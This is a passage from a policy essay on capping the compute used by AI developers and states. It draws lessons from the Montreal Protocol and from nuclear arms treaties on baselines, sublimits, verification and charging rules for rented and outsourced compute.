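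Atmospheric monitoring also has limits. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reports an increase in emissions of another controlled chemical that the researchers could not trace. The regions that their stations could observe well produced only about 30% of global emissions.

### What happens to a country that breaks the rules

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998) sets out the non-compliance procedure. A government can report another government, or itself, and the secretariat can raise a case based on the data it receives. The accused country normally has three months to reply. The case then goes to an Implementation Committee of ten countries, which usually meets twice a year and looks for an "amicable solution". The committee can collect information inside a country only if that country invites it. The full meeting of the parties decides what to do after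 receiving the committee's recommendations.

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists help, warnings and the suspension of treaty rights, such as trading or receiving money, as possible responses. Money matters a great deal because a Multilateral Fund pays developing countries to switch to other chemicals. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 4–8 November 2019* (2019) puts the fund's 2018–2020 budget at $540 million. In the CFC-11 case, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, the fund's executive committee welcomed China's planned enforcement measures and suggested more, and China promised to report its progress at two later meetings.

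This patient approach suits a country that lacks the money or inspectors to comply, but it would work badly for a compute budget. A case can easily take a year to go from complaint to decision, and a state that deliberately exceeded its budget could finish the research in that time. The United States and China also wouldn't depend on a fund for help.

### Counting chips as if they were chemicals

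Most parts of the Protocol have a counterpart for compute:

| Montreal Protocol | Compute treaty |
|---|---|
| Production at chemical plants | AI chips made in a country's factories |
| Imports and exports | Chips that cross its borders |
| Ozone-depleting potential | Performance in H100-equivalents |
| Level in 1986 | Compute on an agreed date |
| Exports to non-members still count | Chips sold to non-members stay on the seller's account |
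| Essential uses and feedstock | Exempt uses, such as some safety research |

Chip production would be easier to monitor than CFC production, because only a few factories can make advanced AI chips. But the weights assigned to different chips would be harder to agree on. Chemistry largely determines a molecule's ozone-depleting potential, and governments have needed to make only small corrections to the agreed values. In 1995, for example, they changed the figure for methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6. How many H100s a chip is worth, however, depends on the work it does and on numerical precision.

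The choice of weight also changes national shares. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch AI data to put China's share of world AI compute at about 11%, measured by the electricity its chips need. The forecast notes that this overstates China's share of performance, because Chinese chips do less computation per watt. China would therefore prefer a baseline in gigawatts, while the United States would prefer one in H100-equivalents.

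The biggest difference is that chips last. A country uses up most of its CFCs and has to buy more, so a limit on new supply eventually limits use. A chip keeps computing year after year. The right formula for chips is

stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + production + imports − exports − chips retired.

The Institute for Progress reports that earlier generations of AI chips were used to train frontier models for roughly four years. Suppose a country has 10 million H100-equivalents, retires its chips after four years, and has been growing its stock 3.3-fold a year, the same rate as the world's. It must have added about 7 million in the past year. If a treaty froze its yearly purchases at that level, as the Protocol first did for CFCs, the stock would still grow to nearly 17 million in one year and 28 million in four. To keep the stock at 10 million, the country could add only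 about 200,000 in the first year, because few of its chips would be old enough to retire.

A freeze on purchases is therefore quite loose, while a freeze on the stock would at first stop nearly all chip sales. A treaty could instead cap the number of operations performed each year. At 40% utilisation, 10 million H100-equivalents perform about 1.25×10^29 FLOP a year. Under such a cap, a country could buy as many chips as it liked if it left enough of them switched off, but other countries would need a way to confirm that those chips were off. The durability of chips does help inspectors in one way, because they can count a chip again the following year but cannot recount CFCs already released from a spray can.

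Computation also leaves no lasting trace in the air. Researchers could discover the CFC-11 emissions without China's permission because the gas reached their instruments in Hawaii, South Korea and Japan. A data centre uses electricity and gives off heat, so outsiders may be able to tell that it is running, but not whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. An agreement on compute would need inspectors, company records or devices in the data centres to provide the kind of evidence that atmospheric measurements provided for CFCs. Even with those measurements, about five years passed between the start of the CFC-11 increase in 2013 and the first published report of it.

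### Baselines when everyone is growing

A baseline set by past use favors the countries that grew first. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States has about 75% of total performance and China 15%. If every country had to halve its compute, the United States would still have five times as much as China. Because the United States has about 4% of the world's people and China 17%, American compute per person would remain roughly twenty times China's.

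The baseline date matters more for compute than it did for CFCs. Suppose two countries start with equal compute, and over the next year one quadruples its compute while the other doubles it. A baseline at the start gives each country half of the total, while a baseline one year later gives them two thirds and one third. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share will rise from 11% to about 15% by 2031. If Beijing expects the same, it has a reason to delay the baseline.

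The Protocol based its quotas on a year that had already ended. Doing the same for compute would prevent countries from buying chips just to enlarge their quotas, but it would ignore data centres under construction, which at present growth rates may soon hold more compute than all the existing ones. An exemption like the Protocol's for unfinished CFC plants could therefore be larger than the baseline.

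Countries would also have reasons to both overstate and understate how many chips they had, whereas with CFCs the main temptation was to overstate. Claiming extra chips would get a country a larger quota, though inspectors could ask to see them. If it hid some instead, its quota would be smaller, but it could use the hidden chips in secret.

The United States has tried something close to national quotas on its own. A January 2025 rule, since withdrawn, capped exports of AI chips to a large middle group of countries, which had no say in their limits. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, the rule also required big American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States. Such a rule can work only while one country controls the supply of chips, and it does not limit that country's own use.

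### The bargain between the United States and China

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario describing what the group thinks governments should do. Its central proposal, Plan A, is the most detailed plan so far for an agreement between the two countries. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate nearly all existing ones and put them in data centres that the other side can audit. They would agree on a ceiling for AI capabilities and raise it together. Other countries would have little say, but in exchange for joining they would get data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth.

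Plan A is not a compute budget, because it lets compute grow enormously while it holds back software. But it does imply a division of the world's compute. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, gives the shares:

| | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| In 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |

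The American lead over China would shrink from ten to one to less than two to one.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the technique, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China gives way. The essay argues that governments sign agreements to avoid settling each dispute by strength. Avoiding that matters even more under Plan A, which lets each country destroy the other's data centres if the other breaks the deal. The essay also argues that a suitable procedure is unlikely to exist, because any rule that Washington liked would probably be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would give other countries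 the deciding vote.

One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better design. They thought openness about research and the threat of mutual destruction would already be significantly better than no agreement.

Under the Montreal Protocol's 1987 text, two thirds of the parties voting could tighten the limits if they accounted for at least half of total consumption, and the decision bound all parties, including those that had voted against it. If the threshold were half of total compute instead, the United States could block any change alone, but China could not. The treaty as later amended requires separate majorities among developing countries and among the others. A similar rule that put the United States and China in separate groups would give each a veto, and many disputes would end in deadlock.

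But the 1987 treaty also provided that the 50% cut would take effect automatically unless two thirds of the parties, accounting for two thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. A compute treaty could similarly set national budgets for several years ahead, which would apply unless both governments agreed to change them. Neither side could then gain a larger budget just by refusing to negotiate. Disputes like the one over the Chinese company's technique would be less frequent, because a budget does not require governments to approve each new method, but that dispute would remain unresolved. Governments would still have to agree on chip weights and exemptions, and a technique that made every FLOP more useful would let developers do more within the same budget.

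Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* makes the more serious objection that a shared danger does not settle which country keeps the lead. Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, and Friedman expects Washington to reject it for that reason. If the agreement preserved the American lead, Beijing would see it as a way to hold China back. Inspections can't solve this problem because they only show whether a country is keeping its promises, and each side would still have to trust the other's first declaration of its compute. Friedman reports that members of the team behind Plan A individually give it a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and that they estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously damaged within ten years.

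Forethought has the same worry about relative power from the American side. If the agreement broke down and a race began, China would have a much better chance of winning than it has today. As a safeguard, the plan has each country keep about as much compute in reserve as it had before the deal, out of the other's reach. If both destroyed each other's active data centres, the American lead would return to about ten to one. But this gives China a strong reason not to carry out its threat to destroy American data centres, even if the United States cheats.

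CFC quotas were easier to negotiate than compute budgets would be, because every country's quota was heading towards zero. A generous baseline was therefore valuable for only ten or twenty years. Countries also had little reason to feel threatened if a neighbour had more refrigerant. Shares of a compute budget may matter indefinitely, and the amount of compute a country is allowed to use affects its economic and military strength.

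Growth in total compute makes Plan A's division less painful. Forethought calculates that the total would increase about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The United States would then have over 4,000 times as much compute as before, even though its share would have fallen by more than half. If the total stayed constant, it would have to give up 56% of its compute to reach the same share.

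A small amount of growth would avoid that cut. If the United States kept what it had and all the new compute went to other countries, the world total would have to grow only 2.3-fold to reach Plan A's shares for 2040. China's compute would meanwhile rise almost sixfold. An American government might accept this if it feared uncontrolled AI more than it feared China, or if it expected to lose its lead anyway. The reply to the LessWrong essay similarly argues that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to want a deal.

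Friedman would start smaller, with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that either side can reverse, and outside help with disputes. For compute, the two countries could begin by exchanging figures on their largest civilian data centres, without agreeing to any limits. This would not settle each country's share, but it would give both governments a record from which they could later choose a past year as the baseline.

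## Leaving the holder free to divide its total: ceilings in naval and strategic arms treaties

A compute budget needs rules on how freely the state or developer holding it may use it. The Montreal Protocol let each country choose which CFCs to cut first, as long as the weighted total fell. Arms control negotiators call this "freedom to mix", meaning that a treaty sets a total and each side chooses what to fill it with. Several arms treaties gave this freedom but still capped some of the choices, for reasons that also apply to limiting the largest training run within a compute budget.

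### Battleships, cruisers and a missing total

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 halted a race to build battleships. It capped the total tonnage of battleships and similar large warships that each navy could have as it replaced its old ships: 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons, but within that limit each country could divide its total as it chose. The US Navy, for example, could have fifteen ships of the largest size or twenty-one of 25,000 tons.

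Aircraft carriers had separate totals, but the negotiators could not agree on one for cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval history, Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted. The treaty instead limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Navies soon made this the standard size for new cruisers and could build as many as they could afford until another treaty added totals in 1930.

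A per-run limit without a budget could easily have the same result.

### Why some weapons had their own limits

The later treaties between Washington and Moscow covered the long-range land-based missiles (ICBMs), submarine missiles and heavy bombers that could reach the other country. SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1979, allowed each side a combined total of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers at first and 2,250 from 1981. Neither country ratified it, but both kept to its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group.

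By then many missiles carried several warheads that could each hit a different target. When based on land, such missiles gave both sides a reason to fire first. Suppose two countries have 100 missiles each, all in silos, and one warhead is enough to destroy a silo. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker must use all 100 to destroy the other side's missiles, and has none left. If every missile has ten, the attacker needs only 10 missiles and keeps 90. Submarines are harder to find and destroy, and bombers take hours to arrive and can turn back.

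The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II) dealt with this through three nested sublimits. At most 1,320 of the 2,250 weapons could be multiple-warhead missiles or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. At most 1,200 of those could be missiles, and at most 820 of the missiles could be on land. A country that used every allowance would have 820 multiple-warhead missiles on land, 380 on submarines, 120 cruise-missile bombers and 930 other launchers and bombers. It could replace 100 of the land missiles with submarine missiles, or 100 of the submarine missiles with bombers, but not the reverse, so each government could change its mix only towards weapons that both considered less dangerous.

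A missile with ten warheads still counted as one launcher. START I, signed in 1991, therefore added a total for warheads, and New START did the same in 2010. The main limits for each side, once any reductions were complete, were:

| Treaty | Totals | Limits inside the totals |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II (1979) | 2,250 missile launchers and bombers | 1,320 with multiple warheads or cruise missiles, including 1,200 missiles, including 820 on land |
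| START I (1991) | 1,600 missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads | 4,900 warheads on missiles; 1,540 on heavy ICBMs; 1,100 on mobile ICBMs |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | 1,700–2,200 warheads | None |
| New START (2010) | 800 launchers and bombers; 1,550 warheads | 700 deployed missiles and bombers |

Under START I, a country that wanted all 6,000 warheads had to put at least 1,100 of them on bombers. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* also limits heavy ICBMs, the largest land-based missiles, to 154. This limit halved the number of warheads on the Soviet Union's heavy missiles. Mobile ICBMs had their own limit because American officials doubted they could count the missiles reliably in peacetime or find them in a war.

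New START dropped the limits on particular types of weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), the United States had become less worried about Cold War theories of how a nuclear war might start, and wanted flexibility for its own forces. Russia objected to special limits on mobile missiles because only Russia had them. The United States now agreed that missiles that are hard to destroy could make a crisis less dangerous. Russia was also adding fewer than ten missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s.

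A sublimit therefore depends on a judgment about which uses are dangerous, and such judgments can change within twenty years. They may change faster in AI, so a regulator should be able to revise a compute sublimit without renegotiating the whole budget.

New START kept one inner limit. A country with 700 deployed missiles and bombers could have only 100 spare launchers and bombers, which restricted how quickly it could put stored missiles into service.

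### When a bomber counts as one warhead

Under New START, each side counted the actual warheads on its deployed missiles, but each deployed nuclear bomber counted as one warhead whatever it carried. New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement*, a critical analysis of the treaty, says that the United States had 44 nuclear-capable B-52 bombers and 16 B-2s at the time. These would have counted as 60 warheads, leaving 1,490 for missiles. If each B-52 carried 20 weapons and each B-2 carried 16, the bombers could deliver

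44 × 20 + 16 × 16 = 1,136 weapons.

The legal total would be 1,490 + 60 = 1,550. The real total would be 1,490 + 1,136 = 2,626, or 69% more.

In practice the gap between deployed and counted warheads was smaller. Kristensen (2010), of the Federation of American Scientists, estimated that the United States then had 2,100 deployed strategic warheads, which the new rule would count as 1,650, and that Russia had 2,600, which would count as 1,740. Kristensen also pointed out that undercounting bomber weapons left room for more warheads on missiles, which are faster and more dangerous than bombers. If all 1,136 bomber weapons in the example had counted, the United States would have had room for only 414 warheads on its missiles.

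Both governments knew that the number was artificial. Neither keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers day to day, so an inspector would find none to count on board. According to Kristensen, the Americans wanted to count the weapons stored at bomber bases, but Russia refused to let inspectors into the bunkers. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) calls the figure of one a compromise, and says American negotiators had favoured bombers for some 40 years because they are slow and can turn back. START I, for example, counted most American cruise-missile bombers as ten warheads each, although they could carry twenty.

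These reasons explain why the negotiators needed an arbitrary number, but not why it had to be so low. Kristensen asked why they had not chosen ten or twelve. At twelve per bomber, the 60 American bombers would have counted as 720 warheads. The low figure helped both governments politically, because they could announce a limit 30% below the previous one while keeping their forces much as they were.

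New START also limited how far a country could exploit the rule, because each deployed bomber counted toward the limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. If a compute budget counts some use at a reduced rate, it needs a similar second limit, such as a maximum number of chips for that use.

START I had a stricter rule for missiles. Each side counted the other's launchers and multiplied the count for each type of missile by a fixed number of warheads, usually the most that type had carried in tests. A country could claim a lower number for some types, but if it removed more than two warheads from a missile, it had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one.

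A compute budget would work the same way if the regulator assumed high utilisation unless a developer could prove a lower figure. If the regulator assumed 50% and the developer reached only 40% but could not prove it, the developer would lose a fifth of its budget.

The Moscow Treaty had no common counting rules. The United States counted the weapons stored at its bomber bases and Russia counted no bomber weapons, so their totals did not measure the same thing. AI companies' compute totals would also not be comparable if each company used its own definition of capabilities R&D.

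Even a detailed definition can be disputed. The New START protocol defined a mobile launcher as a launching mechanism together with the "self-propelled device" that carries it. Critics pointed out that a railway wagon is not self-propelled, and asked whether Russia could put missiles on trains without counting them. Defenders replied that another clause covered any device intended for launching an ICBM. A definition of AI chips should depend on what the chips can do rather than on current designs.

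### How each side checked the other's total

Under New START (the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*), the two governments shared a database of the missiles, launchers and bombers it covered, including their locations. They updated the warhead totals every six months. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, usually its serial number. Each side had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory and report when a missile moved between sites. Both could use satellites to look for discrepancies, and the treaty forbade them to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them.

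These rules made cheating easier to recognise. The treaty did not limit the number of spare missiles, but keeping a missile anywhere other than its listed location was a violation. An analyst who spotted one in the wrong place could report it without knowing how many missiles Russia had.

Each side could also make 18 short-notice inspections a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Ten were at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places with only undeployed ones, such as storage sites. At a missile base, the hosts gave the inspectors a list of how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover to protect secrets.

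Ten missiles a year is a small sample, but it can reveal cheating on a large scale. If a fraction f of the missiles carry extra warheads and the inspectors choose at random, the chance of finding at least one such missile in ten inspections is

1 − (1 − f)^10.

If a country cheats on 10% of its missiles, inspectors have a 65% chance of catching it within one year and an 88% chance within two. If it cheats on 1%, the chance is only about 10% a year, but so few extra warheads would hardly change the military balance. An AI developer that mislabels 1% of its research would not gain much either, unless that 1% is one very large training run. An auditor should therefore check every large run and sample only the smaller jobs.

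### The end of New START

Both countries met New START's limits by the deadline of February 2018, and in 2021 they extended the treaty for five years, the most it allowed. But inspections had stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023, Russia suspended its implementation of the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* discusses the possibility that Russia slightly exceeded a treaty limit in 2024. The United States could no longer check this by visiting Russian bases.

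In September 2025, Russia offered to observe New START's central limits for another year after the treaty ended. The United States did not reply, according to the Arms Control Association, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries now have no binding limit on their long-range nuclear weapons.

Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the United States and Russia talked. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue and that Washington wanted a "better" agreement that included China. Moscow was still waiting for negotiations to begin in late September, according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

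On 19 November, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps toward limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two countries make deep cuts before it joins any talks, which was a slightly hopeful sign.

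New START had a fixed expiry date, so its limits lapsed when the governments failed to agree on anything new. Compute budgets that applied until both governments agreed to change them would avoid this. A government could still withdraw, as either side could from New START with three months' notice, but it would have to do so openly.

### A budget with a limit on the largest run

Suppose a regulator gives the example developer 2×10^27 FLOP a year for capabilities R&D, and adds a sublimit of 2×10^26 FLOP for training any one model. The developer could then choose among plans like these:

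| Plan for the year | Training large models | Other research | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models of 2×10^26 FLOP | 2×10^27 | 0 | Yes |
| Two models of 2×10^26 FLOP | 4×10^26 | 1.6×10^27 | Yes |
| Experiments only | 0 | 2×10^27 | Yes |
| One model of 10^27 FLOP | 10^27 | 10^27 | No |

The second plan is probably the most realistic, because a developer that did no other research would soon run out of improvements to put into its models. The regulator would only have to check the total and the size of the largest models, not judge which experiments were worth doing. If the largest models already tested took about 10^26 FLOP, the sublimit would allow the next ones to use twice as much.

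To imitate SALT II, the regulator could add a limit between these two. For example, it might cap the combined compute of all runs above 10^26 FLOP at 6×10^26 FLOP a year. The developer could then train three models of the largest permitted size, or train two and run more experiments, but it could not cut experiments to train a fourth such model.

This middle limit would have the same weakness as the naval limit on cruisers. A run of 9.9×10^25 FLOP would not count toward it, and the developer could fit twenty such runs into its budget. Because the budget already limits the total, the middle limit seems worth adding only if there is evidence that having many large models is dangerous in itself.

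Other uses of a budget may also be more dangerous than the largest training run. People who expect an intelligence explosion worry mainly about AI agents taking over AI research. They might prefer a sublimit on the compute those agents use, for example 20% of the budget, or 4×10^26 FLOP a year.

Such a rule would address their concern more directly, but it would be hard to apply because a regulator would have to distinguish inference by agents doing research from inference by models practising tasks during reinforcement learning. A limit on the largest run is easier to start with because big runs are hard to hide.

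### Why chips are harder to limit than missiles

New START allowed each country at most 800 launchers and bombers, while the example developer alone has the equivalent of a million H100s. If its fleet quadrupled in a year, it would add more than 8,000 H100-equivalents a day. A database could hold every chip's serial number, but inspectors could not become familiar with individual chips as they did with individual missiles, so they would have to count by building or by rack.

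The arms treaties limited what a country had, while a compute budget limits what a developer does over a year. A missile that was in its silo in January is normally still there for inspectors to count in June, but counting a developer's chips in June won't show that it used too much compute in January. The evidence of that use is in logs and meters, and the developer may control both.

The most important difference from weapons is that a chip can easily be switched from one use to another. The same chip can train a model in the morning and run models for customers in the afternoon. Under New START, a country could remove a missile silo from its total by blowing it up or filling it with gravel. Before the United States could stop counting its B-1 bombers, it had to show Russia that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons.

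This flexibility could hide a lot of research. Suppose the example developer sets aside 210,000 H100-equivalents for customers, and half of them are free for twelve hours every night. At 40% utilisation, those 105,000 could perform

105,000 × 9.89×10^14 FLOP/s × 0.40 × 1.58×10^7 s ≈ 6.6×10^26 FLOP

in a year. If the developer secretly used them for research, it would exceed its budget by about a third without buying a chip or turning a customer away.

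New START had a rule for weapons that look alike. A country could not normally keep nuclear bombers and converted, non-nuclear bombers of the same type at the same air base. A compute treaty could similarly require developers to do capabilities R&D and serve customers in separate data centres. In the example, the data centres serving customers would have spare capacity at night equivalent to about 5% of the developer's fleet, which the developer could offer at a discount for work that can wait until morning. Inspectors would still have to confirm that nobody did research there, but any research they found would be a violation, so they would not have to measure how much there was.

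## Deciding whose budget is charged for rented and outsourced compute

So far the example developer has used its million H100-equivalents as if it owned them all, but real developers often rent. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), cloud partners own nearly all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025, and added CoreWeave and SpaceX in 2026. A budget that counted only the chips a company owns would leave out nearly all the compute these two developers use.

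### Chips that run another company's model

Most rented chips are easy to assign, because the developer pays for them and decides what they do. Chips that a cloud company owns and uses to sell access to a developer's model, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do, are harder to assign. Epoch AI considers it debatable whether these chips belong in the developer's total. The developer may earn money from them, though less than when it serves customers itself, but it may have no control over them and so be unable to move them to research.

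The companies' accounts don't settle whose budget to charge, because developers account for this compute differently. Anthropic pays for the compute behind these products, books all the revenue, and passes a share to the cloud company. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's products and did not pay for the compute. Epoch AI follows each company's treatment and estimates that the choice of treatment changes a developer's total by around 10 to 25%.

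Contracts also change. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue when Microsoft runs OpenAI's models. If compute were charged to the companies that receive revenue from it, this compute would have stopped counting against OpenAI's budget in April, even though the chips were still doing the same work.

It seems better to charge a chip to whoever can decide what it does next. This rule matters most under a share cap. Suppose a cloud partner serves the example developer's models on 250,000 H100-equivalents that the developer cannot redirect. If those chips counted as the developer's, a 15% cap would allow it 187,500 H100-equivalents for research instead of 150,000. Under a fixed budget for all compute, the developer would instead argue that the chips were not its own.

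A great deal of compute is also used outside the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta probably used less than half of that. The rest, more than eight times the example developer's fleet, went to smaller AI developers, systems that recommend videos and advertisements, and many other uses. A developer that had used up its budget could pay some of the companies using this compute to do work for it.

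This outside supply may shrink. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute, their compute grows a third faster than the total, and they have about 80% within five years. But for now, a budget for the leading developers needs a rule for work done on other companies' chips.

### Three ways to charge the same work

Suppose the example developer owns 60% of its chips and rents the other 40% from a cloud company, and its budget for capabilities R&D is 2×10^27 FLOP a year. Its own research uses 1.5×10^27 FLOP, spread evenly over the fleet, so 9×10^26 FLOP run on chips it owns and 6×10^26 on rented ones. A contractor uses another 2×10^26 FLOP, on the contractor's chips, to make synthetic training data for the developer. The developer also trains a model with a partner, which takes 4×10^26 FLOP, half on each company's own chips.

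A regulator could charge the customer who directs the work or the company that owns the chips. It could also make both of them record the work, and then cancel one of the two entries. The developer's account would look like this:

| Work | Charge the customer | Charge the owner | Record both and cancel one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own research on owned chips | 9×10^26 | 9×10^26 | 9×10^26 |
| Own research on rented chips | 6×10^26 | 0 | 6×10^26 |
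| Synthetic data from the contractor | 2×10^26 | 0 | 2×10^26 |
| Half of the shared run | 2×10^26 | 2×10^26 | 2×10^26 |
| Total | 1.9×10^27 | 1.1×10^27 | 1.9×10^27 |

If rented compute is charged to the customer's budget, the developer holds the records. Dean and Larsen take this approach and would have each company log all the compute it uses, not just what it owns. The rule would barely affect small customers, because a university that rents a few dozen chips has no compute budget and nothing to report. The weakness is that only the developer reports its use. If it leaves out the contractor's compute, its reported total drops to 1.7×10^27 FLOP, and the regulator has no second document to compare it with. The developer could also rent chips in the name of a shell company.

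Charging the owner relies on facts that are easier to check. Chips sit in buildings where inspectors can count them, and a few companies own a large part of the total. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. But in the example, this rule doesn't charge the developer for 8×10^26 FLOP that it ordered. The developer could also avoid being charged for the other 1.1×10^27 FLOP by selling its chips to a finance company and renting them back.

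The owner rule also disadvantages small customers. A cloud company with its own budget would have to ration research computing and would probably favour customers with the largest contracts. If the budget covered only capabilities R&D, the company would have to ask every start-up and university what their jobs were for. The rule makes more sense for a state's budget, because a government can take responsibility for every data centre on its territory, whoever rents the chips.

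If both parties keep records, the cloud company enters 6×10^26 FLOP as work done on its chips and names the developer as the customer. The developer enters the same work as rented compute. If the entries agree, the regulator cancels the cloud company's entry. If the developer has entered nothing, the charge stays with the cloud company until someone explains the difference. This gives the cloud company a strong reason to identify its customers correctly.

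The same method works with more intermediaries. A finance company may own chips that one cloud company operates and rents to another, which then rents them to a developer. Each company passes the charge on, so only the developer's entry remains. Entries should be in chip-hours, because cloud companies bill by the hour and may not know how many operations a customer performed. The regulator can convert the hours into FLOP.

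Cloud companies could spare small customers by reporting everyone below some minimum as a single total, without names. A minimum of 10^24 FLOP a year is about what 80 H100s can do at 40% utilisation, and renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $1.4 million. The developer would need 600 front companies to keep its 6×10^26 FLOP of rented research below that minimum, which would be difficult if the cloud company checked who was paying the bills. But a dishonest cloud company could invent the customers. The check is also weaker when both parties belong to the same group, as when Google supplies Google DeepMind.

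Matching two sets of records still looks like the best rule for companies. It charges the developer whose research the budget is meant to slow, and part of the evidence comes from a supplier that would itself be charged if it couldn't name the customer.

All three rules charge each partner in a shared run for half of it, which keeps the sum of all budgets correct. But if the law also limits any one model to 2×10^26 FLOP, each partner in a 4×10^26 FLOP run would appear to be exactly at that limit. The whole run should therefore count toward the per-model limit for both partners.

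The choice is less clear for the budget itself. If the charge is split, ten developers could each put 10^27 FLOP into a common research programme and share everything it found. Each would use half of its budget and get the results of 10^28 FLOP. To prevent this, a regulator could charge every partner for the full amount, which would put the example developer at 2.1×10^27 FLOP, 5% over its budget. But companies would then have less reason to share work, and might each repeat experiments they could have done once. Splitting the charge is probably good enough for an occasional shared run, but not for a permanent alliance of the leading developers.

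### Affiliates, joint ventures and spun-off companies

A developer could also increase its total budget by splitting into two companies. If every developer had a budget of 2×10^27 FLOP, the two companies would have 4×10^27 FLOP between them. The obvious remedy is to treat companies under common control as one budget holder, and to divide the original budget between them if they really separate.

A budget could count a developer's compute together with that of its affiliates, as California's SB 53 does for revenue but not for compute. It could also use the law's definition of affiliates, which covers companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner.

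Export law offers a numerical test of ownership. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of advanced chips, keeps an Entity List of organisations that face special restrictions. In September 2025, BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* extended those restrictions to any company in which listed organisations together hold at least 50%. Under a similar rule for budgets, three developers could not avoid a charge by each taking a third of a joint venture.

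A 50% threshold gives owners a reason to keep their stakes at 49%. BIS also told exporters to treat a significant minority stake or overlapping boards as a warning sign to investigate, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Warns Industry About Added Compliance Obligations for New 50% Rule* (2025). There is little experience of how well this works, because BIS suspended the rule after about six weeks, until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

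A minority stake alone is a poor guide to whose budget should be charged for compute. Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic and rent chips to it, but that does not mean they direct its research. Casper and colleagues propose a more useful definition, which treats several legal entities as one developer if they are in a formal partnership to create a model. Suppose the example developer moves a research team into a new company, keeps 40% of the shares, and signs a contract that gives it all the results. The ownership test would miss this, but under this definition the contract would make the two companies one developer.

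The definition doesn't apply without a contract, so a spun-off company could publish a half-trained model for its former parent to finish, and the exemption for free downloads would cover it. A regulator could close this gap by treating spun-off companies as part of the old developer for a year or two, whatever agreements they had signed. That rule would be unfair to former employees who really had left to compete, so it should apply only to companies the developer set up or funded.

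Under a share cap, a company gains nothing by splitting, since 15% of each half adds up to 15% of the whole, but it can again raise its allowance by counting chips that do no research. Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Google DeepMind used slightly less than half of them. If the cap were 15% of everything Google owned, DeepMind could do research with 600,000 H100-equivalents, more than 30% of the compute it uses. A regulator should therefore count research across the whole group, but calculate the 15% only from the chips that the AI developer can direct.

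Double counting would also loosen a share cap. By May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If both companies included it in their fleets, a 15% cap would allow them a combined 45,000 H100-equivalents too many. Companies would soon point out this mistake under a fixed total, where it would make the rule too strict, but they would have no reason to mention it under a share cap.

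### Contractors and rivals' models

Developers can also buy the results of computation without renting any chips or using their own. The AI Futures Project gives the example of an outside company that generates synthetic data, or runs a model's practice attempts for reinforcement learning, and sends back the graded results. This work looks to the outside company like ordinary customer use, which a budget might exempt.

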